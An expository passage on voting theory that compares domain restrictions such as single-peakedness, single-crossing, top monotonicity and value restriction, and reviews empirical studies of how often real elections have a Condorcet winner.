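In Alaska, 94% of the voters who ranked all three candidates had preferences that were single-peaked with Begich in the middle. Even a share this high does not guarantee a Condorcet winner, since Feld and Grofman show that a single exception can produce a cycle. If 50 voters have the ranking abc, 50 have bca and one has cab, the first hundred are single-peaked on the line abc, but a beats b 51–50, b beats c 100–1 and c beats a 51–50.

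The exception matters here only because two of the comparisons are so close. If we can remove k voters so that one alternative beats every rival by more than k votes among the rest, that alternative is also the Condorcet winner in the full electorate, whatever rankings the k voters hold.

Richard Niemi studied partly single-peaked electorates in a 1969 simulation with three alternatives. According to Feld and Grofman, he found that the majority preference is more likely to be transitive when a larger share of voters have single-peaked preferences on a common line and, for any fixed share, when the electorate is larger.

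Cancellation explains both results. Suppose 70% of voters are split evenly among the four rankings that are single-peaked with b in the middle (17.5% each), and the other 30% are split evenly between the two rankings that put b last (15% each). Then 52.5% prefer b to a, and the same share prefers b to c. If voters draw their rankings at random with these probabilities, b's expected margin over each rival is 500 votes in an electorate of 10,000, while chance typically shifts a margin by about 100. With 100 voters, the expected margin is only 5 and chance shifts it by about 10, so b may well lose to a or c.

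A share of 70% is barely more than chance would produce. Each of the six rankings fits two of the three possible lines, so some line always fits at least two thirds of the voters. A large electorate therefore needs only a slight common tendency. Feld and Grofman suggest that the news media could supply one by presenting politics as a contest between left and right, even if most citizens do not think in those terms.

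Feld and Grofman also argue that a small group with consistent views, "even a handful" of voters, can decide the outcome when everyone else's preferences are random, because the random preferences nearly cancel. But the group must be large compared with the margins that chance produces. Among a million random voters, these margins are typically about 1,000 votes, so a handful of like-minded voters is too few, though a few thousand are enough.

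A slight common tendency among voters can also produce a cycle, which leaves no weak Condorcet winner. Suppose abc, bca and cab each have 17% of a million voters and the other three rankings share the remaining 49% equally. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by about 6,700 votes. A large electorate therefore avoids a cycle only if its opinions do not lean towards one, and majority rule does not guarantee that.

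### Top monotonicity

Single-peakedness and single-crossing both make the median voter's favourite a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. In 2011, Salvador Barberà and Bernardo Moreno introduced a weaker condition, top monotonicity, that covers both. Aziz (2014), in *Testing Top Monotonicity*, notes that the condition also covers some older conditions that allow ties within rankings, and that an extended median voter theorem still holds under it.

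*Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) gives two simpler, equivalent definitions of top monotonicity for rankings without ties. One requires that the alternatives can be arranged on a line so that a voter prefers b to c whenever b is somebody's favourite and lies between that voter's own favourite and c. Single-peakedness requires this for every b, including those that nobody ranks first.

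The tax example from the discussion of single-crossing satisfies this condition. The five voters have the rankings dcba, dcab, cadb, acbd and abcd, so nobody ranks b, the 20% rate, first. On the line abcd, c is the only favourite that lies between two other alternatives. Both voters who rank d first prefer c to a and b, and both who rank a first prefer c to d. The profile is not single-peaked because some voters rank b too low, which top monotonicity allows.

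The other definition arranges the voters on a line. For any voter y and any alternative a, all the voters who prefer a to y's favourite must be on the same side of y. Single-crossing profiles satisfy this because the voters who prefer a to y's favourite are grouped together at one end of the line, and y is not one of them.

This version gives a short proof that a winner exists. With 2k + 1 voters, let y be the middle voter. The voters who prefer any given alternative to y's favourite are all on one side of y, so there are at most k of them, and y's favourite beats every other alternative. With 2k voters, at most k prefer any given alternative to voter k's favourite, and the same is true of voter k + 1's favourite, so both are weak Condorcet winners.

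Top monotonicity does not guarantee a transitive majority relation, and neither it nor value restriction implies the other:

- The votes wabc, wbca and wcab are top-monotonic because everyone has the same favourite, but they contain a Condorcet profile.
- The votes abc, bac, cab and cba are value-restricted because c never comes second. They are not top-monotonic. Every alternative is somebody's favourite, so the condition amounts to single-peakedness, which fails because every alternative also comes last.

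Single-peakedness on a tree does not imply top monotonicity either. The votes axbc, bxca and cxab are single-peaked on a star with centre x, and x beats each of the others 2–1. A top-monotonic profile with an odd number of voters always has a winner that some voter ranks first, but no voter here ranks x first.

### How often real preferences satisfy the restrictions

Bredereck and colleagues write that real elections are almost never single-peaked, single-crossing or value-restricted. They attribute this to "maverick voters", whose preferences depend on a different factor from everyone else's, such as religion.

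The broadest test is in Boehmer and Schaar (2022), *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. Such tests usually use PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, but most of its elections have few candidates or many ties. Boehmer and Schaar therefore collected rankings from sports, music charts and indicators such as the quality of life in cities. In the Tour de France elections, for instance, the "voters" are the stages of a race and the "candidates" are the riders. They drew 500 elections from each of twelve datasets, 6,000 in total, each with 30 voters and 15 candidates.

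| Property | Elections that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 79 | 1.3% |
| Single-crossing | 138 | 2.3% |
| Value-restricted | 383 | 6.4% |
| Condorcet winner | about 5,160 | 86% |

Even these few structured elections give little evidence of a left–right line or anything like it. 77 of the 79 single-peaked elections came from weekly rankings of the same fighters, and those rankings hardly change from week to week. In 78 of the 79, every voter had the same favourite.

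Most of the other elections were not close to single-peaked either. Only about half of the 6,000 elections could be made single-peaked by removing 23 or fewer of their 30 voters. Single-peakedness is hard to satisfy with 15 candidates, but it is also rare with fewer. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study by Nicholas Mattei in which only 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections based on Netflix film ratings were single-peaked.

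Evidence from political ballots is scarcer. Boehmer and Schaar report that Xin Sui and co-authors analysed two sets of ballots from Ireland's 2002 general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes. No single line fitted even 5% of the voters. Using two lines is a weaker condition, because it only forbids a voter from ranking a candidate below two others if that candidate lies between them on both lines. According to Elkind and colleagues, the best pairs of lines fitted 47 to 65% of the voters.

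Much of this improvement arises because two lines exclude so few rankings. With five alternatives, the lines abcde and deabc have the same middle alternative only for the triple a, b, c. They therefore exclude only the rankings that put b below both a and c, and two thirds of all rankings fit.

With nine alternatives, we can use the same trick with a group of five and a group of four, putting one group first on one line and the other first on the second line. A ranking then fits if it is single-peaked within each group, which holds for 16/120 × 8/24, or 4.4%, of all rankings. Only 0.07% fit a single line. Adding the second line lets 63 times as many rankings fit, so the rise from under 5% of voters to about half is weak evidence that Irish politics has two dimensions. Random rankings would fit much less than 47% of the time, so the ballots do have some structure. But up to half of the voters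 still do not fit, and even a perfect fit would not guarantee a weak Condorcet winner.

### How often real elections have a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 98.7% |
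| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The American elections had five candidates on average and the Scottish ones seven. Even with four alternatives, only about 84% of random electorates with 11 voters have a Condorcet winner, a much lower share than in the real elections.

Other recent counts agree. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections. Scottish wards usually elect several councillors, so *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) looked for a group of candidates, one per seat, who each beat every candidate outside the group. It found no such group in only 18 of 1,049 elections. These collections probably overlap, so we cannot simply add the counts.

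A candidate whom most voters rank first is automatically the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune's database of 182 American elections leaves out elections with such a candidate. An earlier study of 147 of the remaining elections found only one without a Condorcet winner.

That election was probably the 2021 contest in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, one of two American cases in Todd and Volić's data. About 10,000 people voted. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. The other case was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46, so 24 such swaps would have broken the cycle.

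Online polls have a Condorcet winner less often partly because they are small. Those with one had 33 voters and nine options on average. In such small groups, ties are common and chance can easily reverse a majority. Ties also explain many of the cases without a Condorcet winner in Boehmer and Schaar's data, where every election has an even number of voters. Another 8% of their elections had only a weak Condorcet winner, so 94% had at least a weak one.

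How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on how much the voters have in common, as well as on size. Elections based on city rankings, in which each "voter" is a different measure of the quality of life, had a Condorcet winner only 37% of the time, compared with about 96% in the datasets whose voters agreed most.

Incomplete ballots make the figures for political elections less certain. Three in ten of the Alaskan voters ranked only one candidate, and the studies treat such voters as indifferent among the rest. Their full preferences might have produced a different winner, or a cycle. Surveys can avoid some of this problem by asking people about every candidate. Regenwetter and colleagues examined four datasets from the US National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, and found a transitive majority preference in each, although all four violated value restriction.

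### What exact restrictions still offer

An exact restriction on the permitted rankings guarantees a weak Condorcet winner before anyone votes, however many voters hold each ranking. That guarantee is useful even if most elections have a Condorcet winner anyway and almost none satisfy the restriction. Net value restriction and similar conditions can explain a result only after the votes are in, and checking them takes about as much work as counting the pairwise votes.

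Such a guarantee also protects against strategic voting. Suppose a committee of five keeps the current policy, c, unless another policy beats every alternative. The members' true rankings are cab, acb, acb, bac and bca, so a beats both b and c by 3–2 and replaces c. But if the first member reports cba instead, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 3–2. No policy beats both others, so the committee keeps c, the first member's favorite.

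The true rankings in this example are value-restricted because b never comes second, but the false ranking breaks the restriction. If the committee could rule out ballots with b in second place, every possible set of votes would have a Condorcet winner, and no member could gain by lying.

Ruling out ballots is rarely acceptable, but single-peakedness can make it unnecessary. When members choose a budget, each can report just a favourite amount, and the committee can adopt the median. This rule is strategy-proof as long as the members' true preferences are single-peaked. Top monotonicity does not give the same guarantee. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* cites a 2023 result by Shurojit Chatterji and Huaxia Zeng that single-peaked preferences are essentially those for which strategy-proof rules depend only on voters' favourites.

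The third advantage is speed, because some voting rules are hard to compute in general. One is John Kemeny's, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Elkind and colleagues describe how restrictions make many such problems easy, though we often need no restriction to compute Kemeny's rule. If the number of voters is odd and the majority relation is transitive, the rule selects the majority ranking, because that ranking agrees with most voters on every pair. Exact structure helps more with rules that elect committees, for which a Condorcet winner is not enough.

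Algorithms that allow for a few exceptions could extend this benefit to real elections, but Boehmer and Schaar conclude that most of their elections are too far from any of the restrictions for such algorithms to be practical. Finding the exceptions can also be computationally hard. Bredereck and colleagues prove that finding the fewest voters whose removal makes an election value-restricted is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. The same is true of single-peakedness, but there is an efficient method for single-crossing. If we remove alternatives instead of voters, the problem can be solved efficiently for single-peakedness but is NP-complete for single-crossing.

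Voters in public elections may submit any ranking, so none of these restrictions can replace a rule for cycles. Fourteen of the 1,070 Scottish elections had no Condorcet winner, so an electoral law based on Condorcet winners also needs a way to decide who takes office in such cases.
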